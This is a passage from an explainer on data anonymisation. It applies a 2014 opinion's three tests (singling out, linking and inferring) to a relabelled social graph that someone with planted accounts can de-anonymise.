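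The slides also refer to an older opinion on anonymisation, from 2014, which offers two ways to assess a dataset. The data holder can fully analyse the risk of identification, or check whether anyone could single out a person, link their records or infer information about them. A relabelled social graph does badly on all three counts, because someone with seven planted accounts can single out Ben's node, link it to his name and infer whether he knows Carla.
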